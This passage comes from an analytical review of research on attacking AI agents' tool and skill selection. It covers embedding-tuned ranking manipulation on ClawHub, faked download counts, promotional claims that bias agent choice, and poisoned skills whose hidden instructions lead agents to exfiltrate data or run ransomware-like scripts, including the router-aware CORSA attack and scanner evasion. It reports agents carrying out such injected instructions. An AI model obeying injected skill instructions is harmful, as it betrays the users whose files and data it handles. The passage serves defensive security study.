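Having a model rewrite every description in neutral language cut the fixed text's selection rate with Grok 3 Mini from 89.4% to 22.7%, close to the 20% expected from an even split among five tools. Rewriting helped less against ToolTweak, whose selection rate fell from 81.6% to 48.6% with DeepSeek Chat and from 73.6% to 63.3% with gpt-oss-20B. When the attacker prepared for the defence, ToolTweak's rate with DeepSeek Chat recovered to 59.7%. This may be because ToolTweak's text makes factual-sounding claims, which survive rewriting better than obvious praise does.

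An attacker can also focus on retrieval. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) describes an attack that adds several tools whose embeddings are chosen to crowd legitimate tools off the shortlist. The model's judgement then helps little, because the legitimate tools are missing.

### What changes when the item is a skill

A tool description mainly affects which tool the model chooses. A skill description likewise affects which skill it chooses, but choosing a skill also loads its body, which tells the model what to do next. The attacker therefore has a third objective, which is to get the model to follow hostile instructions in the body.

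Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's forecast. If the agent picks a malicious weather tool, it sends the tool a city name and gets back a result, which could be false or contain a prompt injection. A tool that runs on the user's computer could do more damage. But a malicious weather skill could contain instructions for the agent to read the user's private files with tools it already has permission to use. None of those tools needs to be malicious, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

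Tool descriptions can contain instructions too, so the difference is one of degree. Sneh and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Beurer-Kellner and Fischer that hidden instructions in one tool's description could change how an agent used other tools and expose private messages. The tools were connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. This kind of attack can begin as soon as the model reads the description, even if it never chooses the tool. The same could happen with a skill's description, but the skill's body gives the attacker far more room for instructions.

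Skills also change how the first two objectives interact. In ToolHijacker, the router and the model read the same short description, so text meant for one can interfere with the other. Where a router reads the whole skill file, an attacker could write the body for retrieval and use the description to get the model to select the skill. But the body must then both match likely requests and contain instructions that the model will follow.

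CORSA, a later attack, applies a two-stage objective to skills, and other researchers have tested how a skill's description biases the model's choice. The tool studies give good reason to expect that both stages are vulnerable, but they can't show how often a model would follow a poisoned skill's instructions after loading it, because tools have no equivalent step.

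## Ranking manipulation in a copy of ClawHub's search

In May 2026, Shoumik Saha, Kazem Faghih and Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland tested both stages, retrieval and selection, on real skills. For *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, they took 100 skills from ClawHub, the first 20 listed in each of five categories (email, travel, tax, health and prompt), and altered only each skill's SKILL.md file. They scored the altered skills themselves, partly with a formula modelled on ClawHub's, instead of publishing them and searching the live site.

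In their two best-known results, altered skills outscored the originals in 86% of comparisons, and agents chose altered skills 78% of the time. Both numbers are less alarming than they look, mostly because of what the researchers compared the altered skills with.

### How added text moves a skill towards a query

When a router embeds the whole file, any passage in it can shift the skill's embedding. In the earlier transcription example, skill B's embedding was (0.80, 0.60) and its cosine with the query was 0.8. If B's publisher adds a passage that moves the embedding to about (0.85, 0.53), the cosine rises to 0.85, even though the skill is no better at transcribing audio.

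Honest publishers do something similar when they add words that users are likely to search for. Saha and colleagues instead used software that chose text purely for its effect on the score, and added it to the end of the file. The added text was about 1% as long as the average file. In the paper's examples, it is a string of loosely related or unrelated words, which a person reading the file would probably notice.

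The attacker's options depend on access:

- With score access, the attacker can see how similar a given version of the file is to the query. The software tries many small additions and keeps the ones that raise the score.
- With model access, the attacker can also use gradients to find words that are likely to help.
- An attacker with neither can tune the text on a substitute model, as in ToolHijacker. Researchers call this transfer.

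The study used three embedding models. Two are open models from the BGE family, so the researchers could test both kinds of access on them. The third, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, is closed, so they had only its scores.

ClawHub's search uses OpenAI's model, according to *SDO*, a blog post that examines ClawHub's source code as of March 2026. Anyone can pay to use that model, so an attacker could calculate the similarity scores without sending anything to the registry.

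### Beating the original and beating rivals

This table shows how each kind of text performed against OpenAI's model. The last row is the calculated result with nothing altered.

| Model used to tune the text | Access | Altered skill outscored its original | Average score gain | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's model | Scores | 86.14% | 16.40% | 56% | 65% | 80% |
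| BGE base | Scores | 80.20% | 1.28% | 14% | 27% | 51% |
| BGE small | Scores | 79.21% | 1.33% | 18% | 24% | 50% |
| BGE base | Model | 84.76% | 3.62% | 23% | 28% | 60% |
| BGE small | Model | 85.71% | 3.99% | 24% | 24% | 62% |
| No alteration | – | – | – | 15% | 25% | 50% |

A "win" in the third column means that the altered file scored higher than its original, by any amount, for the same query. Text tuned on BGE small with model access won almost as often as text tuned on OpenAI's model, but its average gain was a quarter as large. The win rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a skill would move up in search results.

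The placement columns are more useful, because they rank each altered skill against the top 20 skills in its category. They still need a baseline, which the paper doesn't give. Each of a category's 20 skills takes a turn as the altered one. If the alterations did nothing, three of the 20 would land in the top three, five in the top five and ten in the top ten, which gives 15%, 25% and 50%. (If the original also stays in the list beside its altered copy, there are 21 entries and the shares are about 14%, 24% and 48%.)

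The direct attack on OpenAI's model moved skills up by an average of 6.69 places, far above that baseline, so it clearly works under these conditions. The transferred text that the researchers tuned with only score access moved skills up by about one and a half places on average, which is the same as the baseline. Transferred text from the attacks with model access did somewhat better, mostly by getting more skills into the top ten. The paper's appendix gives slightly different placements for those attacks, but the pattern is the same.

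Tuning the text on the wrong model can also backfire. When Saha and colleagues tested text tuned on OpenAI's model on the two BGE models, the altered skill outscored its original in only 23% to 24% of cases. In most of the other cases, the added text presumably lowered the score. Even text tuned and tested on BGE small, with access to the model's scores, outscored the original in only 45% of cases. The strong result therefore applies to one embedding model and an attacker who knows that the registry uses it.

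The study did not test the effect of adding ordinary text of the same length, such as a random passage or an honest sentence about the skill's purpose. This control would have shown how much of the direct attack's gain comes from careful tuning. Transferred text raised the OpenAI model's scores in about 80% of cases, but only by about 1%, so perhaps many kinds of added text raise that model's scores slightly.

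The queries were also very simple. The researchers tuned each passage for a category word such as "email" or "tax" and tested it on the same word. A user is more likely to ask for help replying to a client who hasn't paid, and an agent searching on the user's behalf would probably include some of that detail. Text that brings a file closer to "email" might not help it match the longer request. ToolHijacker's test, which used 100 wordings of each task, is much better evidence that an attack will work on requests the attacker hasn't seen.

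Twenty is also a small number of rivals. ClawHub held about 64,000 skills that May, and *Skill-Composer* (2026) gives a later count of over 85,000. Most of them have nothing to do with email, but a skill that ranks in the top ten among 20 may not do so in the full registry, and poisoned skills do much worse against thousands of rivals.

### What a download is worth

Registries such as ClawHub also count popularity, so Saha and colleagues repeated the test with a score modelled on ClawHub's:

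score = lexical match + vector similarity + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The lexical part rewards words that the query shares with the skill's listing, mainly its name. The vector part is the similarity between the embeddings. The last part rewards downloads, but the logarithm makes each further download count for less than the one before. The paper doesn't specify which logarithm it uses, but *SDO* gives ClawHub's as the natural logarithm, which produces these values:

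| Downloads | Added to the score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 579 (average of 3,000 randomly chosen ClawHub skills) | 0.51 |
| 4,565 (average of the study's email skills) | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 0.79 |

The tuned text raises similarity by 16.4% of its original value, so the number of points it adds depends on the skill's starting similarity. If a skill's cosine similarity with the query starts at 0.35, which is plausible for a one-word query and a long file, a 16.4% gain adds 0.057. That is about as much as a skill gains from its first download.

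Because the score uses the logarithm of downloads, the 0.057 gained from the tuned text has about the same effect as doubling the downloads of any skill that already has some. A skill with 579 downloads would need about 600 more to gain as much. The tuned text therefore does little against a rival with far more downloads, but it can decide the order of two skills with similar counts.

This calculation assumes that the vector part of the score is an ordinary cosine. If ClawHub multiplied it by ten, the tuned text would be worth far more than a doubling. *SDO* describes a range of 0 to about 1, which roughly fits scores from the live site. In *How I Got 12 Number One Rankings on ClawHub in 5 Days*, Wei Zhang, who publishes video-editing skills, recorded scores slightly above 3 when the search words appeared in a skill's slug, the short name in its web address, and about 2 at most when they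 didn't. Name matches can add up to 2.5 points, according to *SDO*. If a skill with a score of 3.147 earned all of them, about 0.65 is left for similarity and popularity combined. If it earned fewer, more is left, but the total is too small to include a similarity score many times larger than 1.

An exact slug match alone adds 1.4 points, about 24 times as much as the tuned text in this example and about twice as much as 4,565 downloads. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API* documentation, relevance counts for more than popularity in ClawHub's search, which seems to be true mainly because of name matches. Among skills whose names match the query equally well, popularity can easily outweigh a modest difference in embeddings.

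The formula may understate the importance of embeddings. According to *SDO*, ClawHub first picks about 75 skills whose embeddings are closest to the query before applying the full score. A skill outside that group isn't scored, however popular it is, unless its slug matches the query exactly. Moving a skill from 80th to 70th place by similarity could therefore get it scored. Saha and colleagues didn't test this step, because the competing skills in their test were 20 already known to fit the category.

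### Established skills and new ones

Saha and colleagues tried their formula in two situations. In the first, they gave each altered skill 579 downloads, the average from their sample of 3,000. The altered skills beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases.

The paper doesn't define this baseline exactly. It was probably the original skill with its real download count, since the stated aim was to test whether better similarity could overcome popularity. In that case, the 579 downloads often helped the attacker. The median was 492 downloads for the travel skills, 539 for tax and 551 for prompt, so at least half of the skills in each category had fewer than 579. Even without added text, a copy with 579 downloads would have outranked those skills.

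In the example with a cosine of 0.35, the text would extend that advantage to originals with up to about 1,190 downloads, but not to most of the email skills, whose median is 1,954. The 74% therefore reflects the download counts that the researchers assigned as well as the text. It also seems to come from fewer than 100 skills, because 43 out of 58 is the only fraction with 105 or fewer cases that rounds to 74.14%.

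The second situation was a new skill with no downloads. The researchers collected the 50 newest skills on ClawHub, tracked their downloads for an hour and compared each with an altered version. The altered versions won 47 of the 50 comparisons (94%) at launch and 20 (40%) an hour later.

The formula explains this drop. At launch, neither version has any downloads, so the popularity part is zero for both and even a tiny gain in similarity ranks the altered version first. The original's first download then adds 0.055, which almost offsets the 0.057 gained from the text in the earlier example. A second download brings the total to 0.088, so a couple of downloads in the first hour are enough for the original to overtake an altered version that still has none.

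The speed of the drop is also evidence that the vector part is on the smaller scale. If it were ten times larger, an original would need about 1,300 downloads within an hour to catch up, more than double the average for a ClawHub skill of any age.

The comparison appears to keep the altered version at zero downloads while the original gains them. On a real registry, a skill that ranks higher at launch may also attract more downloads, which would preserve its lead, and the attacker could download it a few times. So the 40% isn't a reliable estimate of what would happen on ClawHub after an hour, but it shows that tuned text gives a new skill only a small lead.

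### Faked downloads on the live site

Faking downloads was once a far more powerful method. The security company Silverfort found that ClawHub had accidentally left open a function that let anyone raise a skill's download count without limit. For *Hijacking trust*, Silverfort's researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars that also sent them each user's name and network domain. They then requested more than 20,000 downloads of it.

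The skill rose to first place in its category, and users' agents ran it about 3,900 times in six days. ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report in March 2026. The Stack had reported a similar case in which a researcher pushed a skill's count above 4,000.

Under the formula, 20,000 downloads add about 0.79 points, roughly 14 times what the tuned text added in the earlier example. The method also requires no knowledge of embeddings. Silverfort sells security products and used the report to promote a plugin for checking skills, but its test ran on the real registry and reached real users, while Saha and colleagues tested on a copy.

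Silverfort also asked its own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the planted skill and said it had the highest score. This is one anecdote, but it shows how a faked download count can affect which skill an agent picks as well as how the skill ranks, because ClawHub passes its score to the agent.

The live search has kept changing. On March 22, ClawHub began checking for an exact slug match first. Zhang reports in *ClawHub Just Changed Its Search Algorithm* that he lost ten of his 12 first-place rankings overnight and regained them after republishing the skills. A later version of OpenClaw's documentation also mentions a cap on popularity's contribution to the score, while the formula in Saha and colleagues' paper has no cap. A low enough cap would reduce the lead of very popular skills and make differences in similarity matter more.

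### Choosing between equivalent skills

In the selection test, Saha and colleagues gave an agent two skills, an original and a copy with one extra sentence in its description. The extra sentence was a claim that the skill was the best available, that the agent should choose it, that its developers actively maintained it, or that it was secure and trusted.

GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B each made 2,000 choices, covering 100 skills, four kinds of claim and five realistic requests per skill. On average, they chose the copy with the added claim 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% the researchers expected from chance. Every model chose it more than half the time, and Gemma and Qwen more than 80%. Claims to be the best and direct requests to be chosen had the largest effects.

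The 50% baseline may be wrong, because models often prefer whichever option comes first. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), Faghih, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of identical tools with identical descriptions. It used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, never used the second tool correctly. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every later test in both orders, so that neither description benefited from its position.

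The skill study has two of the same authors, but its paper doesn't describe swapping the order. In the only candidate list it prints, the altered copy comes first. If the altered copy always came first, a strong enough preference for the first option could produce a result near 77.6% even with no added claim. If the order was random, that preference would cancel out.

The names may also have affected the result. The researchers describe the two skills as differing only in the added sentence, but the altered copies in their examples also have "-pro" added to their names. A model could easily take "-pro" to mean a better version, and Sneh and colleagues had already found that small differences in names matter. Testing the same pair of names with identical descriptions, in both orders, would have shown how much of the 77.6% came from the added sentence.

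Some of it almost certainly did. Order and names can't easily explain why some kinds of claim worked better than others, unless those also varied with the claim. Faghih and colleagues' earlier tests, which controlled for order, also found large effects. These are their averages across ten models, each choosing between an original tool and a copy with an edited description:

| Claim added to the copy | Used the copy correctly | Used the original correctly |
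| --- | --- | --- |
| It is effective and should have priority | 81.8% | 7.3% |
| Its developers actively maintain it | 61.8% | 30.5% |
| A well-known company or person is connected with it | 55.1% | 39.4% |
| It has a large number of users | 51.8% | 43.6% |

The pairs in this table don't have to add up to 100%, because a model could use both tools or neither. The first claim had a far larger effect than the others, though the effects varied by model. GPT-4.1 used tools more when their descriptions mentioned famous names, but such names had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

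*Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, measured its baseline instead of assuming one. Eight models choosing among several installed skills in the same field picked the target skill 15.2% of the time before the manipulation and 63.5% afterwards. This attacker has more control, since the method changes the wording of the user's request as well as the skill's description. The attack works only if the user has installed the skill and copies a prompt that the attacker has published. Still, the result is further evidence that an agent's choice can change a great deal when the skill's abilities haven't changed.

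An agent that chooses the altered copy in the paired test is not clearly making a mistake. The two skills do the same job, so the user loses nothing, and an agent with no other information might reasonably prefer a skill that claims to be well maintained. The danger is that any publisher can easily make the claim, and the agent has no independent evidence for it. A malicious publisher can copy a popular skill, add the claim and put harmful instructions in the body.

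The paired test doesn't show how often that would succeed. Both skills were harmless, and the agent could read their contents before choosing, so it might have rejected a skill that contained a suspicious instruction. The agent also chose between only two skills, while a shortlist of five would give the altered copy three more competitors, some of which might include claims of their own.

The 65% top-five placement and the 77.6% selection rate can't be multiplied to show that the full attack works about half the time. The placement rate comes from one-word queries, while the selection rate comes from detailed requests in tests where the altered skill was always one of the candidates. Saha and colleagues ran a separate experiment on a local copy of ClawHub's review process, in which many malicious skills avoided an outright block. They didn't take any malicious skill through review, search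 and selection in one run.

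## Poisoned skills competing in a large library

The ranking tests on ClawHub skills used harmless copies, so they couldn't show whether an agent would go on to do damage. Other researchers have tested that step by itself, by giving an agent a poisoned skill and recording what the agent does. Against some models, their attacks succeed in more than 80% of runs. But in *Surviving the Router*, an October 2026 study, the poisoned skill first had to outrank 2,000 ordinary ones, and one of these attacks succeeded on only about 10% of tasks.

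### Tests that give the agent a poisoned skill

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, inserted harmful instructions into 23 skills and paired them with ordinary tasks to make 202 test cases. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJect*, generated such attacks automatically. Their method puts a harmful script in the skill's folder and has a language model revise the skill's instructions until a test agent runs the script. *SkillHarm* contains 879 attacks on 71 skills. Hao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill, Two Masters*, tested agents current in late 2026, including Codex with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Code with Haiku 5.5.

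In all four studies the agent already has the skill, but the researchers count different things as success:

| Study | What counts as success | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schmotz and colleagues, ambiguous instructions | The agent carries out the inserted instruction | 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Jia and colleagues | The agent runs the hidden script, whether or not harm follows | 97.2% (GLM-4.7) | 28.7% (GPT-5.4) |
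| *SkillHarm*, attacks within one session | A program finds the intended damage after the run | 86.3% (GPT-5.4) | 27.4% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Hao and colleagues | A check finds the intended damage after at least one of two runs | 96.0% (DeepSeek Pro) | 69.1% (GPT-6 Luna) |

Schmotz and colleagues' headline figure of "up to 80%" seems to be the 79.0% in the table, which comes from instructions that might be legitimate, such as one to back up documents to an outside server. A company could well have approved that, and the agents in this test had no policy on it. When the researchers added a policy against the action, the average success rate for three models fell from 46.8% to 26.1%. For instructions that no agent should ever follow, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals, success in a single run ranged from 8.5% for Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

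*SkillHarm* uses a stricter test and shows that many attacks fail because the agent never opens the poisoned file. One-session attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 27.4% of all runs and 41.3% of runs in which it used the poisoned file. If an attack can't work unless the agent uses that file, Opus 4.7 used it in about 66% of runs (27.4 ÷ 41.3) and missed it in the other 34%. Nearly half of the failed attacks therefore failed because the model didn't use the file, rather than because of its caution, even though the benchmark's builders had picked files that agents often use. Opus 4.7 explicitly refused in 37.8% of runs, while GPT-5.4 refused in 2.8%.

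Another 192 of the attacks take place over two sessions. The first session only changes the skill, and the damage comes when the agent uses the changed skill again. Opus 4.7's overall rate for these attacks was 9.4%, but it was 41.5% when the agent used the poisoned file, almost the same as for the one-session attacks. Dividing 9.4% by 41.5%, as before, shows that the agent used the file in only about 23% of these cases.

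Newer agents are more cautious about scripts unrelated to the user's task. Hao and colleagues therefore attached the harmful action to code that helps with the task, such as a helper that checks a spreadsheet for formula errors. They compared three attacks on Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, allowing two runs each. Their attack carried out its harmful action in 71.8% of cases, compared with 44.7% for a script attack modelled on Schmotz and colleagues' and 12.9% for an adapted version of SkillJect. The agent flagged something suspicious in 6.0% of runs with the helpful code and 56.0% with SkillJect. It also finished the user's task in almost every case, so a user would have had little reason to look for a problem.

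Two details make this comparison less stark. Allowing two runs raises every rate, and if the runs are independent, 71.8% could correspond to a single-run rate as low as 47%. The adapted SkillJect also could repair its text only once, while the original method revises it repeatedly, so 12.9% may understate the original's rate.

### The same attack behind a router

None of these four studies has the poisoned skill compete with others in a large library. Jia and colleagues write that they don't assume an attacker can force the router to select the poisoned skill, so their rates apply only when the agent uses it. *Surviving the Router* measures how often an agent would reach the point of using such a skill.

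The researchers started from the 75 tasks that Zheng and colleagues used to test their routing system, SkillRouter. Of these, 24 need one skill and 51 need several. The easier version of the library has 78,361 skills. The harder version adds 780 that a language model wrote to match a task's topic but not be able to do the task, such as a subtitle skill for a transcription task.

To turn this into a security test, the researchers added eight kinds of harmful payload, including data theft, ransomware and backdoors. They sorted the 75 tasks into eight clusters, such as office documents and data science, with 3 to 13 tasks each, and made one poisoned skill for each combination of cluster and payload. Testing every task with every payload gives 600 task-payload pairs.

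Each poisoned skill competed with a fixed sample of 2,000 benign skills, which included the correct skills for the tasks. An attack counted as a success only if the router ranked the poisoned skill first among all 2,001 and the agent then ran the skill's harmful script.

SkillJect's skills ranked first for 11.0% of the pairs. In their own main test, Jia and colleagues had reported an average success rate of 80.7% across four models, so a rough prediction for the whole attack is:

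80% success once loaded × 11% ranked first = 8.8%

The measured rate was 10.0%. *Surviving the Router* gives the loss from routing as 87% to 97% for existing attacks. A fall from 80% to 10% is a relative loss of 87.5%, which is within that range.

The close match between 8.8% and 10.0% is partly luck, because the 80.7% average doesn't include GPT-5.4, the model in the routing test. Jia and colleagues measured only 28.7% for GPT-5.4, which would predict 3.2%. Dividing 10.0% by 11.0% suggests that in the routing test, GPT-5.4 ran the script in about 91% of the cases where SkillJect's skill ranked first.

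Much of the difference may come from the agent software around the model. Jia and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in Claude Code, while the routing test used Codex. *SkillHarm* also used Codex, and 90.7% of its one-session attacks succeeded when GPT-5.4 used the poisoned file. When the routing researchers moved the same SkillJect skills from Codex to another agent program, OpenHands, the share of first-ranked skills whose script ran fell from 91% to 23%. So a rate like "80% once loaded" depends on the agent program as well as the attack and the model.

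Poisoned skills lose rank because they contain extra text about running a script, which has little to do with the user's request. The benign skills ranked first every time before anyone tampered with them, and the untouched versions are still in the library. Even a small drop in relevance can therefore put a poisoned skill behind its original.

### CORSA's two stages

The researchers then designed CORSA (Cluster Optimization for Router-Aware Skill Attacks), an attack that takes the router into account. A language model repeatedly rewrites a poisoned skill's name, description and instructions, using feedback on how each version performed. The harmful script stays the same.

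For a task t and a version S of the skill, the researchers define two scores:

- Hit(t, S) is 1 if the router ranks the skill first for the task, and 0 otherwise.
- Exec(t, S) is 1 if the agent runs the harmful script, and 0 otherwise.

Stage A looks for the version with the highest total of Hit(t, S) over all the tasks in a cluster. Stage B starts from that version and looks for the one with the highest total of Hit(t, S) × Exec(t, S). The product is 1 only if Hit and Exec are both 1.

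Suppose a cluster has nine tasks. One version of the skill ranks first for six of them, and the agent runs its script in three. Another ranks first for four, and the agent runs its script in all four. Stage A selects the first version, 6 to 4, while Stage B selects the second, 4 to 3. Because Hit is a factor in the Stage B product, more forceful instructions add nothing to the Stage B score if they cause the skill to lose first place.

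If an attacker used the product from the start, nearly all early versions would score zero. A version that ranks first for five tasks but never gets its script run would score no better than one that never ranks first, so the search would have little to go on. Stage A rewards that partial progress. In the study's tests, combining the two goals from the start worked less well, especially for getting the script run.

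The researchers optimized over clusters because a real attacker publishes a skill once and hopes it will match many people's requests. Text written for a single request tends to fit that request's exact wording, while text meant to fit every request would be too vague to rank well for any of them. In tests, skills tuned for one task did substantially worse across the rest of their cluster, which supports the case against optimizing for single requests.

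Another experiment also rewarded text that blended in with the rest of the skill. The resulting skills ranked first more often, but agents ran their scripts less often. This fits the earlier point that getting a skill found and getting it followed take different techniques.

### Success on old and new tasks

This table shows averages over the eight payloads. The fifth column is the success rate divided by the first-place rate. This ratio shows how often the script ran once the skill had ranked first.

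| Test | Attack | Ranked first | Ranked first and script ran | Script ran, once ranked first | User's task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original tasks | SkillJect | 11.0% | 10.0% | 91% | 38.3% |
| Original tasks | CORSA | 32.3% | 22.0% | 68% | 38.8% |
| Reworded tasks | SkillJect | 4.0% | 1.0% | 25% | 25.0% |
| Reworded tasks | CORSA | 30.0% | 11.5% | 38% | 15.8% |
| New tasks in the same clusters | SkillJect | 0.2% | 0.2% | – | 0.0% |
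| New tasks in the same clusters | CORSA | 13.9% | 5.4% | 39% | 11.8% |
| Original tasks in OpenHands | SkillJect | 11.1% | 2.5% | 23% | 33.3% |
| Original tasks in OpenHands | CORSA | 32.0% | 16.2% | 51% | 34.6% |

On the original tasks, CORSA's skills ranked first almost three times as often as SkillJect's. The whole CORSA attack succeeded in 132 of the 600 pairs, a little over twice as often as SkillJect's. The improvement came entirely from ranking, since the agent was less likely to run the script from a first-ranked CORSA skill than from a first-ranked SkillJect one.

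The 22.0% is a best case for the attacker, because CORSA's skills were optimized on the tasks used to test them. Users will ask for things the attacker hasn't seen, so the 5.4% for new tasks, or about one task in 19, is a better guide. That could still be worthwhile for an attacker who publishes a skill once and leaves it up for months.

Rewording the tasks barely affected CORSA's ranking but cut its overall success by almost half. Related requests share vocabulary, which would explain why the ranking changed so little. The agent became much less likely to run the script. The reason for this is less clear, but Stage B may have fitted the instructions too closely to the original tasks.

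With CORSA's poisoned skills, agents completed 38.8% of the original tasks. The poisoning didn't necessarily cause most of the failures, since GPT-5.4 in Codex completed only 45.3% with untouched skills in *SkillHarm*, which draws on the same source of tasks. CORSA's skills did much worse on reworded and new tasks, and a user whose task keeps failing may well remove the skill.

Results also varied by topic. CORSA's skills ranked first for 91.7% of pairs in the office-document cluster and succeeded in 62.5%, but that cluster has only three tasks. In data science, which has 13 tasks, they ranked first for 17.3% of pairs and succeeded in 11.6%.

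The SkillJect results need some caution. In a cluster of nine tasks, the first-place rate of a single skill tested once has to be a multiple of 11.1%. CORSA's rates in those clusters all are, but SkillJect's include 4.2% and 8.1%, which could be averages over several runs or skills. In a few places, SkillJect's success rate is also slightly above its first-place rate, which should be impossible when success requires first place. The gap between 11% and 32% is probably too large to be caused by these inconsistencies, but the 91% in the table could be off by a fair amount.

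The results from the harder library raise a similar doubt. With the 780 on-topic distractors, SkillJect's skills ranked first 16.0% of the time and CORSA's 33.3%, both higher than before. Adding competing skills can't improve the rank of an unchanged skill, so the poisoned skills or the sample of benign ones must have differed between the two tests. CORSA's 19.9% success rate there is therefore weak evidence that the attack still works against tougher competition.

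### Other models and routers

In the main test, GPT-5.4 both wrote the attacks and carried out the tasks. The researchers also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write a set of CORSA skills and tested them unchanged on five models. The attack succeeded on 17.6% of pairs with GPT-5.4, 17.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 15.7% with GLM-5.3-Flash, 13.3% with GLM-5.3 and 6.7% with Qwen3.8-27B. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know exactly which model the victim uses. However, none of the five was a Claude model, and Claude models refused most often in *SkillHarm*.

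To see what happens when the attacker prepares for the wrong router, the researchers tuned skills on three routers and tested them on five. Two of the five, BM25 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, have no reranker. The other three do: SkillRouter, R3 (the router from *Skill Is Not Document*) and a larger pair of Qwen models. Each cell gives the first-place rate followed by the success rate, for one payload per row:

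| Tuned on | SkillRouter | BM25 | OpenAI | R3 | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillRouter | 38.3% / 23.3% | 37.8% / 26.4% | 16.4% / 13.0% | 33.3% / 15.9% | 9.8% / 4.9% |
| BM25 | 37.8% / 15.0% | 51.8% / 31.4% | 20.3% / 15.1% | 38.3% / 27.2% | 14.8% / 13.7% |
| OpenAI | 22.0% / 17.7% | 24.1% / 17.8% | 26.5% / 16.4% | 22.0% / 7.1% | 13.1% / 8.8% |

These rates seem to give every cluster equal weight, including the tiny office-document cluster, so they aren't directly comparable with the 32.3% in the main test. In the table, changing the router usually weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. The attack was weakest against the Qwen router, with first-place rates of 9.8% to 14.8%.

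Transfer was much weaker in the copied ClawHub search, probably because the added words there exploited one model's quirks. CORSA instead produces readable, on-topic text, which any decent router should rate as relevant.

### What the attacker has to know

CORSA's attacker has much better information than ToolHijacker's, who can't query the router. CORSA's attacker can submit versions of the skill to the router's scoring function and see the results. The attacker also knows the target model and can run it privately to check whether it executes the script. The attacker can't see the weights of the router or the model, so the attack works without gradients.

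How realistic this is depends on the system. An attacker can estimate ClawHub's similarity scores fairly easily, but would learn far less about a company's private router and private library. The transfer results suggest that an attacker could practise on a public router instead, but would succeed less often.

The attacker also practises on the exact tasks in the main test and against the same 2,000 benign skills. In the full library of about 80,000, more skills could take first place. Zheng and colleagues note that different authors often publish skills with the same function under different names, so some of the roughly 78,000 skills left out of the test would probably compete strongly for first place. CORSA's first-place rate would very likely be lower in the full library, though the study doesn't show by how much.

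The comparison with SkillJect also omits a simple baseline in which a competent attacker with no access to router scores writes a clear description covering the whole cluster. Without that baseline, it's hard to say how much of the rise from 11.0% to 32.3% required feedback from the router and how much came from writing about the right topics.

### When the agent sees more than one skill

Counting only first place fits a system that loads the top result automatically, but many systems work differently. According to *The Router Within* (2026), Claude Code and Codex let the model choose from all the installed skills. *SkillsVote* (2026) reuses the SkillRouter tasks, and its system returns ten skills for each one. Zheng and colleagues tested agents with shortlists of one skill and of ten.

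*Surviving the Router* counts an attack as failed if the poisoned skill ranks second, but an agent given a shortlist might still choose that skill. This is more likely because 51 of the 75 tasks need several skills, so an agent that loads only one lacks some of what it needs. The 22.0% figure may therefore understate the risk. Some other studies use a looser standard and count any place in the top five as a success.

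A shortlist can also help the user, because the agent can reject the skill that ranked first. Suppose a poisoned skill makes the top ten for 70% of tasks. If the agent selects it in 30% of those cases, the agent loads it for 21% of tasks, less than CORSA's first-place rate of 32.3%. If a persuasive description raises the selection rate to 60%, the agent loads the skill for 42% of tasks.

*MetaCascade* (2026) measures how often agents select a malicious skill when the attacker can change only its metadata. An attack succeeds if the skill enters the candidate set and the agent then selects it. The study doesn't count what happens after selection.

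### Scanning the poisoned skills

A registry could also keep these skills out of the library by scanning them. The researchers ran two scanners, Cisco's Skill Scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, on 2,000 benign skills and 32 poisoned ones (24 from CORSA and eight from SkillJect), all with the same type of payload. Using only their fixed rules, both scanners missed every poisoned skill.

Adding a language model helped, but the choice of model mattered a great deal:

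| Scanner | Language model | CORSA skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Qwen3.8-27B | 18 of 24 | 2.40% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | GPT-5.4 | 2 of 24 | 3.15% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | Qwen3.8-27B | 19 of 24 | 4.20% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 12 of 24 | 8.10% |

*SkillHarm* found a similar dependence on the model. Cisco's scanner caught 55.6% of its one-session attacks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 21.5% with GPT-5.5.

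SkillSpector with Qwen had the best result in the table, but in the earlier example of a registry where 1% of skills are malicious, only about 16% of its warnings would be correct. CORSA's skills were about as easy to catch as SkillJect's, which isn't surprising, because the researchers optimized them for the router and the agent, not the scanners.

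## Copies, false claims and filters in the SkillSec-Eval tests

CORSA's attacker used one well-written skill for each group of tasks. An attacker can also publish the same skill many times or add false endorsements to its description. Badhe and Tiwari tested both methods in July 2026 with SkillSec-Eval, a set of experiments covering the stages from a skill's submission to its later updates. They also tested defences at each stage.

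The SkillSec-Eval tests used 327 harmless skills from a public marketplace, in 15 categories such as database optimization and issue tracking. Each category had 20 to 25 skills with overlapping functions. The search test used 440 queries. Each stage has a separate test, and the selection test starts with a malicious skill already among the candidates. No experiment follows one skill through every stage, so the results don't show how often a complete attack would work.

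### How copies fill a list of five

A similarity search doesn't penalize near-duplicates, so copies with similar embeddings rank next to each other.

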